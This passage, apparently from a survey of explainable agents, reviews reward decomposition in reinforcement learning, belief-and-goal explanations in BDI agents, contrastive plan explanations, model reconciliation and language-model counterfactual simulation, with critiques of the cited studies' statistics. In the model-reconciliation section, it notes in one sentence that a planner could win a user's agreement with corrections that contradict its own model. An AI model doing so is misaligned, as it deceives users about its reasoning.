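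Sets of reasons also catch cases that Debrief's one-at-a-time deletions miss. Suppose an action has three advantages of 3 points each and one disadvantage of 5. No single advantage is necessary, because the other two still outweigh the disadvantage, so MSX⁺ contains two of them. But the program uses an arbitrary ordering to choose the two, and the person asking doesn't learn that the third could have replaced either one.

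### How people used the reasons

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested decomposed rewards on 124 people, none of whom studied computer science or had taken a course in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it controlled a tank and had to attack one of four objects each turn. They predicted each of 14 decisions before seeing what the agent did. One group saw no explanation. A second saw bars for six types of predicted reward, such as points for destroying an enemy fort. A third saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affected the agent's predictions, and a fourth saw both the bars and the maps.

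At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = .005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored higher than those who had not (p = .012), while the evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = .086). Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars.

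Predictions did not improve in the same way. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to another, and no group got better over time. On four decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly. On three others, the people with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. In one of these, people without explanations correctly expected the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health. Some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), the longer report of the experiment, describes the mental effort as disproportionately high.

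These participants saw every bar for every possible attack, 24 in all, rather than a minimal set. Their overload is good evidence against showing people the whole record. The experiment did not test whether two reasons and one drawback would have helped them more.

### When the forecasts are wrong

Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent often predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly units, even when it was about to attack an enemy. This was odd because the agent attacked friendly units only when it had no other option. Anderson and colleagues traced this "paranoia" to SARSA, the learning method they had used. During training the agent sometimes made random moves to explore, and some of these hit friendly units. Its predictions still reflected the risk of such accidents after the random moves had stopped.

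Juozapaitis and colleagues show how errors of this kind depend on one detail of the learning method. After each action, the agent adjusts its estimate for each type of reward towards the reward it has just received plus a discounted estimate of what will follow. For that second part it must assume some next action, and three methods assume different ones:

| Method | Next action assumed | Effect on the separate estimates |
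|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best one for that type of reward alone | Each estimate can assume a different future |
| drSARSA | The one the agent takes next, including random moves | They describe the agent as it behaved while exploring |
| drQ | The best one for the total reward | They describe the agent's actual policy, once learning has converged |

In a small grid world with gold and treasure, an HRA agent stopped directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall until the game ended. Taking the treasure would have finished the game. The agent added together two estimates, one calculated as if it would collect the gold later and the other as if it would collect the treasure later, so walking into the wall scored higher than going for either. If someone had asked why it went right rather than up, "for the gold" would have been a faithful answer, because the gold estimate made the total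 for going right higher. But the agent never went to get any gold, so a reason that faithfully explains an action may not reliably predict what will happen next.

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that drQ reaches the correct estimates if the agent stores a separate value for every state and action and keeps trying them all. The proof does not cover the neural networks that agents need for larger problems, although drQ's estimates came close to the correct values in the grid world. So did drSARSA's, which means the exploration error doesn't always matter. In another test, HRA learned large positive estimates for types of reward that could only be penalties. Training produced small positive errors early on, and later updates magnified them. The overall Q-value would have hidden this problem, but it was visible in the separate estimates because a penalty can't be positive.

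Correct estimates can still produce an explanation that surprises the user. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, with a penalty for crashing and small additional rewards to guide its learning. Near the landing pad, where one would expect the crash penalty to matter most, the agent's minimal explanation cited the rewards for slowing down and getting closer to the pad. The crash penalty hardly influenced its decisions, though a person writing a justification for the landing would almost certainly have mentioned crashing.

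A reward bar also reduces the agent's future to one number, without showing the steps by which the agent expects to earn the reward. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore combine the bars with a summary of the agent's general strategy. Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), argue more broadly that methods built for single decisions don't explain how an action serves a long-term objective, or how the agent expects to handle the consequences. They think researchers in planning, reinforcement learning and robotics have worked on this too separately. Their open questions include how an agent should explain a change of plan and how it should account for events that its model did not include. Reward bars are of little use for such events,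 because they show only the types of reward that the designers defined.

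## Reasons taken from beliefs, goals and preferences, 2004 to 2023

Debrief explained the decisions of a simulated pilot, and much of the later work on explaining agents through their beliefs and goals also came from training simulations, in which software plays some of the people a trainee deals with. In 2004, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso described a system that explains the tactics of small military units. Harbers, Broekens and colleagues say in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* that virtual players must behave as real people would, and that trainees must be able to understand why they act as they do.

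A trainee who sees a virtual firefighter walk into a room full of gas may think the character is reckless, when in fact it had no belief about the gas. Sado and colleagues note that showing trainees what a character believed can correct such assumptions. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior*, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer follow Malle in looking for the beliefs and goals behind an intention, because from the intention alone the asker learns only that the character meant to do what it did.

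### One belief or one goal

Harbers's agents kept a log of their past mental states and actions. When someone asked about an action, an algorithm searched the log and picked out certain beliefs or goals. Each algorithm followed a fixed pattern, always taking the item from the same place relative to the action. Suppose the virtual firefighter walks to the fire truck:

| Pattern | Answer |
|---|---|
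| The goal directly above the action | I wanted to get an explosion meter |
| The goal above that one | I wanted to measure the danger of an explosion |
| The belief that enabled the action | I believed there was an explosion meter in the truck |
| The link to a later step | I had to be at the truck before I could take out the meter |

All four answers can be faithful at once, so faithfulness doesn't help a designer choose between them. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2010) therefore asked 20 people who were not firefighting experts which of the four they found most useful for each action in a series. The choice depended on the action and its context. People often liked goals and hardly ever chose links. When the action was one of several ways to reach a goal, they preferred beliefs.

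In *Do You Get It?*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues (2010) found much the same with a cooking agent. They randomly assigned 30 people to one of three types of explanation and asked them to rate how natural each explanation sounded and how useful it would be for learning to make pancakes. Explanations that gave a goal were generally rated highest, but again a belief was more helpful when the agent had chosen between alternatives. That makes sense, because alternatives serve the same goal, as the three ways of getting coffee do.

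Both samples were small, and Broekens and colleagues had only about ten people for each type of explanation. *Personalised self-explanation by robots* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2017) compared 19 children with 19 adults. Participants read scenarios about an assistant for a fictitious child with type 1 diabetes and chose either one belief or one goal to explain what the assistant did. The belief and the goal both came from directly above the action in the agent's tree of goals and beliefs. Both groups preferred goals, adults more strongly than children. The children had type 1 diabetes themselves, so they may not have needed the facts a belief would have given them. Kaptein and colleagues warn that the preference could be different elsewhere.

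Winikoff and Sidorenko have a more basic objection: the earlier patterns explain only what made an action possible. In their example, someone who usually cycles home takes the bus because no bicycle is available. "I had money for the fare" is a faithful explanation, since this belief did enable the bus ride, but the person had money on other days too. The explanation needs to mention the missing bicycle, which concerns an option the person didn't take. To find it, an algorithm has to search sideways in the tree as well as upwards.

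### How the agent chooses between options

A goal-plan tree can break up a goal in two basic ways. Either the agent must achieve all of several subgoals, in a fixed order or in any order, or it needs only one of several options, each with its own condition. The single actions at the bottom of the tree have preconditions (what must be true before the agent can act) and postconditions (what the action brings about). For example, paying at the coffee shop requires money.

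When the conditions of two options both hold, the tree doesn't determine which one the agent takes. Programmers often decide this by the order in which they list the plans in a file. The only true reason such an agent could give for its choice is that one plan was listed before the other, much as MYCIN asked some of its questions in the order of its rule numbers. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017) proposed in *No Pizza for You* that the agent choose according to values that matter to its user, such as health or wealth. They argued that a few stable values could explain many decisions, and that a user who knew them could predict new ones.

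Their example is a robot that orders meals for an elderly person. It can get pizza from a local company or from a cheaper multinational, heat up a frozen meal, or make toast. It chooses as follows:

1. The programmer notes how much each plan or action raises or lowers four values: desire, health, wealth and sustainability. Pizza, for example, adds 20 to desire.
2. The agent keeps a current level S(v) for each value *v*, and compares it with a target T(v). The level falls over time if nothing happens to support the value.
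3. The importance of a value is its relevance to the goal at hand, sal(v, g), multiplied by the square of any shortfall:

   CI(v) = sal(v, g) × (max{T(v) − S(v), 0})²

4. A constraint solver searches the tree for the combination of choices that makes the sum of CI(v) over all the values as small as possible.

Squaring gives a large shortfall much more weight than a small one, and a value that has reached its target stops counting. The solver has to consider the whole tree because choices depend on each other. For example, a robot that has chosen pizza can't then heat a frozen meal. When a result depends on something unknown, such as whether the weather will allow a walk to the pizza shop, the agent averages the possible results, weighted by probability.

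In one test, all four targets are 100, all four values are equally relevant, and the current levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. Cranefield and colleagues report that the solver chose the local pizza. But their published figures don't lead to that choice:

| Value | Current level | Local pizza | Frozen meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | 110 | +20 | +10 |
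| Health | 50 | −3 | +10 |
| Wealth | 80 | −20 | −7 |
| Sustainability | 20 | +8.5 | +15 |
| Sum of squared shortfalls afterwards | | 9,521 | 6,554 |

The frozen meal is better for all three values that are below target, and desire no longer counts. Unless the program used a rule that the paper doesn't give, there is an error in the formula or the example. This matters for explanation because the formula gives no weight to the obvious reason for the pizza, which is that the user wanted it.

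Cranefield and colleagues left the use of values in explanations to later work. *Why Bad Coffee?* took up a simpler form of it in 2018 and in a longer version in 2021. Each option in the coffee tree is labelled with its quality, cost and distance, and the mechanism assumes that the agent has a consistent order of preference among the options. The mechanism can therefore report that the agent preferred the shop to the kitchen, and on which attributes the shop was better, but not where the agent's priorities came from.

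### What the explanation function collects

The core of *Why Bad Coffee?* is a function that takes a question of the form "why did you do A?", the goal-plan tree and the trace of the agent's actions, and returns a set of reasons. It works down from the top of the tree and skips any branch that the agent had not started before A, since that branch can't have influenced A. Winikoff and colleagues build it up from these cases:

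- **Preconditions.** For each relevant action, the function includes what had to be true for the agent to perform it.
- **The chosen option's condition.** Where the agent chose between options, the function includes the condition that allowed the chosen one.
- **Conditions that ruled options out.** For every other option whose condition was false, it includes that fact.
- **Preferences.** For every other option that was available, it includes a statement that the agent preferred the one it took.
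- **Preparatory links.** If A brings about something that a later action requires, and the later action can only follow A, the function reports that the agent did A in order to do the later action.
- **Goals.** It adds the goals above A in the tree, but leaves out a goal that only groups alternatives. The agent will explain that it wanted to get coffee from the shop, and won't add that it wanted coffee.
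- **Failed attempts.** If the agent tried an option without success, the function reports the attempt, and ignores the failed branch in all the other cases.

When Ann is out and a staff card is available, the function gives five reasons for going to the shop. Besides the agent's money, Ann's absence and the preference for the shop over the kitchen, it reports that the agent had to go to the shop to get the coffee there and that it wanted to get coffee from the shop. Only two of the five concern options that the agent didn't take. Which two depends on the circumstances, although the agent goes to the shop every time:

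| Circumstances | Reason given about the office | Reason given about the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is out, a card is available | Ann was not in her office | The agent preferred the shop |
| Ann is in, a card is available, and the agent likes the shop best today | The agent preferred the shop | The agent preferred the shop |
| Ann leaves just before the agent arrives, a card is available | The agent tried the office and failed | The agent preferred the shop |
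| Ann is out, no card is available | Ann was not in her office | No staff card was available |

The last row shows a weakness in the function, which compares preferences only among options whose conditions were met. Without a card, the kitchen is left out of the comparison, so the explanation omits its poor coffee, which was also a reason the agent didn't go there.

The function is fast enough to use in practice. The unoptimised 2018 program took less than a tenth of a second for trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes, and one real application that Winikoff and colleagues mention had a tree of 57 nodes. They also point out that the agent does not have to be a BDI program. If it isn't, the tree models some other mechanism, and the explanation is only as faithful as that model.

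A second algorithm selects further among the reasons and puts them into English. If quality matters most to the agent, it explains that the shop has the best coffee and that quality is the most important attribute. If the agent took the kitchen's coffee for its price and closeness, the explanation includes the worse quality. In another example, the agent starts near the shop and cares equally about quality and price. It explains that the shop is better on quality and distance, but leaves out that the shop is also the most expensive of the three. The minimal explanations of Juozapaitis and colleagues set gains against losses, so readers would be less likely to think that the chosen option had only advantages.

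The function only explains things that the agent did. If someone asks why the agent didn't go to Ann's office, the function returns ⊥, which marks a question that does not make sense. The relevant fact is in the decision record, and the function includes it in its answer if the person asks about the trip to the shop instead. This workaround fails when the agent did nothing in place of the omitted action, as when it could have left Ann a note but didn't. Winikoff had already defined "why not?" questions for programmers in *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions*, and in 2026 he extended the coffee mechanism to questions of the form "why X rather than F?".

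### Which explanations people preferred

The first evaluation used the coffee story. Winikoff and colleagues recruited 109 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and split them at random into three groups. Each group read that a visitor named Jo had got coffee from a different one of the three places. Everyone then ranked five explanations that the researchers had written by hand. These are the ones for the group in which Jo used Ann's machine, in shortened form:

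| | Contents | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Valuing and belief | It was the best coffee available, and I had no money |
| E2 | General valuing | It was the best coffee available |
| E3 | Specific valuing | It was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's |
| E4 | Beliefs | I had no money, and Ann was in |
| E5 | Goal and belief | I wanted coffee, and Ann was in |

E5 follows Harbers's approach. Overall, people preferred E1 and E3, both of which include valuings. E2 came last except in the group where Jo had gone to the shop. E2 was a good explanation in that case because the shop's coffee was the best of the three.

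The detailed results support this less firmly than the summary suggests. The rankings differed significantly within every group, but the results of the follow-up pairwise comparisons varied. In the group where Jo used Ann's machine, E1 and E3 were significantly better only than E2. In the shop group, the only clear result was that E4 did worse than all the others. Winikoff and colleagues also conclude that valuings alone are not sufficient, because two groups preferred E1 to E3, but that difference wasn't significant in any group.

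The second study tested the preparatory links and goals as well. Winikoff and Sidorenko received 74 complete responses, mostly by advertising in business school lectures, emailing students and posting on social media. Participants imagined a phone assistant called SAM that had bought them a bus ticket home without asking, although they usually walked or cycled. They pressed a button marked "please explain" and received five explanations in random order:

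| | Valuing | Beliefs | Goal | Link | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | joint second |
| E2 | yes | yes | | | first |
| E3 | yes | | | | joint second |
| E4 | | yes | | | joint last |
| E5 | | yes | yes | | joint last |

To separate the effects of the components, Winikoff and Sidorenko used a rank-ordered logit model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks a favourite from all five explanations, then a favourite from the remaining four, and so on. The model estimates how much each component changes the odds that someone will prefer an explanation, holding the other components constant. Including a valuing raised the odds by about 1,002%, to 11 times as high. Beliefs raised them by 127% and goals by about 72%, a difference that was not significant. Including a link lowered the odds by about 69%.

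The figure for valuings is probably too precise. E2 differs from E4 only in having a valuing, so comparing the two should give the same figure. But in the estimates for whole explanations, the odds of preferring E2 were about 4.7 times those of preferring E4. That is still a large effect, and valuings rank first on either calculation.

The result for links is less certain because only E1 included one, and E1 was also the longest explanation, so people may have disliked its length. Winikoff and Sidorenko acknowledge this and don't recommend dropping links yet, although Harbers's participants had also rarely chosen them. SAM's link was that it needed to buy a ticket so that the user could take the bus, which hardly anyone would need explained. People might value a link more when the later step is less obvious, as when the firefighter walks away from a fire to fetch a meter.

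Participants could, however, dispute the valuing, in which SAM said that the bus was the fastest available way home and that it believed speed mattered most to the user. Someone who walks home for the exercise can see at once that SAM is wrong about their priorities, which the explanation "a bicycle was not available" doesn't reveal.

Still, these rankings measure what people like to be told. No agent made any of the decisions, so a false valuing that sounded equally sensible would presumably have ranked just as high. Participants in the second study also rated whether each explanation was comprehensible, but those ratings only record whether they thought they understood it. The study didn't test their understanding by asking, for example, what SAM would do on a day when a bicycle was available. Nor did it test whether they relied on SAM correctly, accepting its good purchases and cancelling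 its bad ones. It asked people whether they trusted SAM because it could explain itself, and their answers correlated moderately (0.46) with their general trust in technology. But nobody saw SAM without explanations, so the survey can't show how much trust the explanations added.

Sado and colleagues cite work by Hase and Bansal which found that the explanations people rated as good were not necessarily the ones that helped them predict what a system would do. Abdulrahman and colleagues gave 91 university students advice from a virtual character, with explanations that cited beliefs, goals or both. They found no difference between explanations that cited only beliefs and those that cited only goals. Explanations that cited both did not significantly change students' intentions to join a study group, which the character had recommended.

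Kaptein and colleagues (2019) went further and recorded what people did. For two and a half to three months, 48 children with type 1 diabetes, aged 6 to 14, used a health-support system that explained the tasks it set them. Each explanation gave one belief, one goal or an emotional reason, such as that the task would make the assistant happy. The only significant result was that children who received explanations did the tasks less often. The researchers suggest that some children read what a task was meant to teach and decided they already knew it. If so, those children understood the explanations and used them to decide which tasks to skip.

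## Why the agent did not follow another plan, from 2017

The coffee agent chooses among three options that a programmer wrote for it, so it can store a reason for rejecting each option it passes over. A planner instead uses a model of its world to search for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting situation to the goal. The model describes both, along with the available actions and the preconditions, effects and cost of each. Even small problems allow far more sequences than a planner can examine one by one. If a user asks why the planner didn't do the job in a different order, it may never have considered that order. The decision record then holds no reason for rejecting it, and a program has to work out the answer after the user asks.

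### Planning again with the user's suggestion

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, first studied what people ask about plans. They showed 15 people videos of three plans and collected 168 questions, 157 of them why-questions. The most common kind asked why an action was in the plan (75 questions), while 17 questions asked why an action was missing. Krarup and colleagues class about 90% of all the questions as contrastive, but this figure depends on reading "Why is this action in the plan?" as "Why is it in the plan rather than left out?"

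Their worked example is a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, must take one pallet to shelf 6 and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot has to set up a shelf before either robot can unload there, and only one robot fits at a shelf at a time. In the planner's solution, Tom sets up both shelves and Jerry carries both pallets, which takes 20.003 minutes. But Tom passes the second pallet early on, so a user might ask why he doesn't load it. The program answers as follows:

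1. It turns the question into a constraint: Tom must load the second pallet at shelf 6.
2. It adds the constraint to the model. The loading action gets an extra effect, which records that Tom has performed it, and the goal now includes that record.
3. It runs the same planner on the new model.
4. It checks that the new plan also works in the original model.
5. It shows the two plans side by side, with their costs and the differences highlighted.

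The new plan takes 23.502 minutes. Tom has to set up shelf 1, go back to shelf 6 for the pallet and return, and Jerry can't deliver the first pallet until Tom has left shelf 6. The program doesn't provide this explanation, so the user has to work it out from the two lists of actions. The user can then add another constraint and repeat the process.

A planner can also satisfy a constraint with a plan from which the user learns nothing. When a user asks why Tom didn't set up shelf 4, the new plan has him set it up, but nobody uses it. Krarup and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter constraint that requires the added action to contribute to a goal. In the resulting plan, which takes 29.003 minutes, Tom puts the first pallet down on shelf 4 and immediately picks it up again. The plan now depends on shelf 4 only because of this pointless stop, and a user could wrongly conclude that any good use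 of the shelf adds nine minutes.

Replanning is usually quick. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about 12 standard planning problems, and the typical question added less than four seconds to the planning time. One took 117 seconds longer than the original problem, and another took 245 seconds less because the constraint narrowed the search. For 86 questions, the planner found no plan within the limit, which was three minutes for most problems. In those cases, the user can't know whether such a plan is impossible or just hard to find, because proving that no plan exists is difficult.

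On the harder problems, many of the random constraints led to better plans than the original. The largest drop in cost was 84.83, about a third of the original plan's cost of about 256. Krarup and colleagues see this as a benefit, since a user's question can improve the plan. The result also means that the true answer to some "why not?" questions is that the planner hadn't found the better plan.

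Twenty volunteers then used the system to understand the warehouse plan. Ten saw the costs and highlighted differences, and the other ten saw the two plans side by side without them. The first group asked 5.1 questions on average and the second 3.7. Median satisfaction with the explanations was 4 out of 5 in the first group and 3 in the second. Krarup and colleagues report a p-value of about .0000001 for this difference, but a test on 20 people could give such a small value only by treating each rating as a separate observation, which overstates the evidence. Both groups got the new plans, so the study measures the value of showing the costs and differences rather than the value of replanning.

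### Correcting what the user believes

A user may find a plan odd because they are wrong about what the agent can do. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat explanation as the correction of such mistakes. Their example is Fetch, a robot with an arm, which has to carry a block to another place. It picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves, and puts the block down. The user thinks that tucking the arm is a waste of time because their model of the robot lacks three facts:

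- (a) Moving requires a tucked arm.
- (b) Moving requires a lowered torso.
- (c) Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The robot doesn't need to list all three. It looks for the fewest corrections after which its plan is also the best plan in the user's model. Let π* be the robot's plan, M̂ the user's model after the corrections, C(π*, M̂) the cost of the plan in that model, and C\*(M̂) the cost of the cheapest plan in it. An explanation is complete if

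C(π*, M̂) = C\*(M̂)

A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that achieves this. For Fetch, (a) is enough, since a user who knows it will see that the arm must be tucked. Every correction has to bring the user's model closer to the robot's. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, a planner could win the user's agreement with corrections that contradict the robot's own model.

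A complete explanation can stop working when the user learns more. If the user later discovers (b) but still doesn't know (c), they will think the robot forgot to lower its torso. An explanation is monotonic if it remains complete whichever of the other differences the user later learns. A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest set of corrections with this property. Chakraborti and colleagues give (b) and (c) as this set for Fetch.

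That answer doesn't explain why the robot tucked its arm, at least if plans are judged only by their number of actions. Fetch can also lower its torso without tucking its arm, so a user who knows only (b) and (c) will think that this would have worked just as well. The robot's plan still counts as optimal because it ties with this alternative. Corrections (a) and (c) do answer the question, and they are also monotonic and equally few, but the definition gives no reason to prefer them. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users value such theoretically equivalent corrections differently.

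Finding these sets can be slow. To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts from the user's model, tries combinations of corrections from the smallest up, and works out the best plan for each. In one block-stacking problem, this took 18 seconds when the two models differed in three places and 6,850 seconds, nearly two hours, when they differed in ten. Monotonic explanations generally take longer. In one simulated rover problem, the program took 2,093 seconds to find a monotonic explanation and 101 seconds to find a minimally complete one. A faster approximate method skips the full optimality check, but on two delivery problems it returned three corrections when a complete explanation needed five. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) offers another algorithm for finding the smallest explanations, based on methods from logic.

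The method also assumes that the agent knows the user's model and that the user can find the best plan as well as the agent can. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) relaxes the first assumption by giving the agent a probability distribution over what the user believes. Krarup and colleagues' method doesn't need the user's model, because the user supplies the constraints. Čyras and colleagues describe the two approaches as working in opposite directions, since one changes the user's model and the other changes the system's. The difference matters when the user knows something the robot doesn't, such as that a corridor is blocked.

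In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation - An Empirical Study*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people would explain plans in this way. Participants played a search-and-rescue robot that had an accurate map, working with a teammate whose map was out of date. Each participant explained 12 plans by marking corrections on the teammate's map. Twelve people had to show that each plan was correct and optimal, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations matched the minimally complete ones. So people can produce such explanations when they have a reason to be brief, but they didn't do so by default. In both groups, more people thought the map corrections were necessary than thought they were sufficient, and many added notes in their own words.

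### Goals that rule each other out

A plan may also leave out some goals because the agent couldn't achieve them all. In oversubscription planning, the agent has to meet all its hard goals and as many of its soft goals as it can. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues developed a way to explain what it leaves out, and *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) describes and builds on this work. Their method looks for minimal unsolvable goal subsets, which are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one goal would make the rest achievable.

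Suppose, as an invented example, that the coffee agent has an hour for four errands. Getting coffee takes 30 minutes, posting a parcel 40, returning a library book 25 and watering the plants 10. There are three minimal conflicts:

- coffee and parcel (70 minutes);
- parcel and book (65 minutes);
- coffee, book and plants (65 minutes).

The agent gets the coffee and returns the book. If the user asks why it didn't post the parcel, the agent should mention both conflicts that involve the parcel, because removing one would still leave the other. The same was true of the two facts that kept the agent out of the kitchen.

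*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) uses language models to discuss such conflicts with users, and pairs the conflicts with minimal correction sets. A correction set contains goals that the user could give up to make the rest achievable, and it is minimal if giving up only some of them would not be enough. Each correction set must include at least one goal from every conflict. In the example, the user could give up the parcel and any one other errand, or give up the coffee and the book to keep the parcel and the plants.

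A conflict between goals applies to every possible plan, not just the two being compared. "No plan includes both the coffee and the parcel" is true however the planner searched. But it doesn't explain why the agent gave up the parcel rather than the coffee, which depends on the agent's preferences, or what makes the two goals incompatible. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) explains more concretely why no plan exists by looking for a point that every plan would have to pass through but the agent can't reach, such as the only doorway into a room.

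The planner can need a lot of computation because there are many sets of goals to check. Ten goals have 1,024 subsets, and in the worst case the planner has to decide for each whether a plan exists. *RADAR-X* (2020), a planning interface, has the same difficulty with the user's suggestions. When no plan can include all the actions a user proposes, it searches for the subsets that clash, and long suggestions have too many subsets to search.

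### Whether the comparison explains the plan

All these answers justify the plan without showing how the planner found it, and Krarup and colleagues accept this about their own method. It works with any planner because it doesn't rely on the planner's inner workings, so it can't directly answer questions about the planning process. In the warehouse, the planner might have examined Tom's delivery and rejected it, a rule of thumb might have steered the search away from it, or the planner might have stopped before reaching it. The user would see the same comparison in each case, but an engineer trying to find out why a planner misses good plans needs to know which of these happened. Some of the volunteers also noticed that this information was missing, and one wanted explanations "showing the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided".

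The objection is weaker when the planner guarantees an optimal plan. Such a planner can't stop until it has established that no better plan exists, including among plans it never wrote out in full. It has therefore already established that Tom's delivery can't be faster, even if it never considered that delivery specifically. The later comparison adds only the size of the difference, which is accurate only if the second plan is optimal too. Model reconciliation assumes a planner of this kind. For large problems, though, planners often return the best plan they can find in the time available. The objection holds for those planners, and in the cases where a random constraint produced a better plan, the comparison doesn't even justify the original.

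Krarup and colleagues cite a tool by Magnaguagno and colleagues that displays the planner's search tree. But a user would have to find the relevant branch, and the tree has no branch for a plan that the planner never reached. For someone who only has to decide whether to accept the plan, comparing it with an alternative may well be more useful.

### Changing the situation in a simulator

Another way to learn why an agent acted is to change the situation and see whether it still acts the same way, as Debrief did with a simulated pilot's memory. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a system that explains the actions of simulated vehicles and lets a language model choose the changes. AXIS draws on a psychological theory about why people blame a crash on a drunk driver rather than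 on the tree the car hit. According to the theory, people imagine similar situations, and in these the crash tends to happen when the driver is drunk but not when the driver is sober. Without that tree, a drunk driver would probably still have crashed.

The language model has four commands. It can add a vehicle ("add"), take one away ("remove"), make one behave differently from a given moment ("whatif"), or look up what one was doing ("what"). In one scenario, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows down to turn right, and vehicle 0 moves into the left lane. A user asks why, and AXIS goes through these steps:

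1. It removes vehicle 1, and vehicle 0 now stays in its lane.
2. It puts vehicle 1 back and makes vehicle 0 stay in its lane. This reduces safety, efficiency and the distance between the vehicles.
3. It looks up what vehicle 1 was doing at the time, and finds that it was changing lanes to the right.
4. It looks up vehicle 2, which was giving way, and concludes that it had no influence.
5. It combines the results into an answer: vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 had blocked its path and was slowing it down.

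The simulations in steps 1 and 2 provide different kinds of evidence. Removing vehicle 1 shows that vehicle 0's decision depended on it, which helps explain the decision. Forcing vehicle 0 to stay in its lane shows that the alternative would have been worse, which justifies the decision but doesn't show that vehicle 0 compared the two. The final text can make this difference unclear. For example, one of the models described the lane change as "deliberate" and gave its benefits as the purpose. That may be right for a vehicle whose planner maximises such benefits, but the simulation alone doesn't show it. The evidence from removing vehicles also depends on the other vehicles reacting in the simulator as they really would.

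Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with five language models. For comparison, each model also explained the scenarios without the simulator. Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged how well each explanation matched one by an expert, on a scale from 1 to 5. It also used the explanations to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. Each cell gives the result without AXIS and then with it:

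| Model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

They report that correctness rose by at least 7.7% for every model, although the scores in their table give just over 7% for DeepSeek-R1. The way they chose the explanations probably inflates these gains. AXIS writes a new explanation after each simulation, about five on average, and they used the one with the best combined score for correctness and preference. The models without the simulator had only one attempt. Picking the best of five scores raises the average even if the simulations add nothing. The predictions are a better test, although the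 same choice affects them, and their results are mixed. With no explanation, Claude predicted the goal correctly 56% of the time and the next action 53% of the time, so for two of the models, it predicted actions less accurately with the AXIS explanations than without any.

AXIS also has trouble with causes that the language model doesn't test. In two scenarios another driver behaved irrationally, and the models mostly failed to account for this, apparently because they treated all drivers as following the rules. In three others a building or another obstacle hid a vehicle. The prompt included a warning that there might be hidden vehicles, but the models either missed the hidden cause or treated every other vehicle as hidden. A search through every possible change would cover these causes, but it would need many more simulations.

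*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) also concerns automated driving. It describes explaining as selecting causes within a conversation, where answers should be concise, reliable and relevant. In its example, another vehicle suddenly merges and the automated vehicle (AV) makes an emergency stop, although it could have slowed gently or kept its speed. The method uses recordings to estimate how often each action follows each situation, without rerunning the AV's decision. Researchers supply a list of desires the AV might have, such as avoiding collisions, and the strength of an intention is the probability that the AV will go on to fulfil that desire from its current situation. The method answers "Why did the AV stop?" by saying that the AV had a strong intention to avoid collisions and that stopping served it.

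Montese points out that a high probability on this measure can mean either that the car is pursuing an outcome or just that the outcome is easy to achieve. A car in a one-way tunnel will almost certainly reach the exit, whatever it is trying to do. She proposes comparing the probability with the highest the car could achieve if it chose every action to bring about that outcome. She also wants the car to report its priorities, for example that it first meant to change lanes safely and then put safety ahead of the lane change. This is work in progress, and she reports no experiment on it. Even accurate estimates would only describe a pattern in the car's behaviour. A car that had learned to brake when something comes close could show the same pattern without weighing a lane change against safety.

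## Justifying an action withheld because of a rule or value, from 2018

When an agent withholds an action because of a rule or value, naming the rule only partly explains the decision. There was usually also a reason to act, and the person asking may want to know why the rule outweighed it, or to argue that it shouldn't have. If the agent's designers wrote down its rules and how they rank, the explanation can come from the same rules and ranking that determined the decision.

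### Arguments about a care robot's next action

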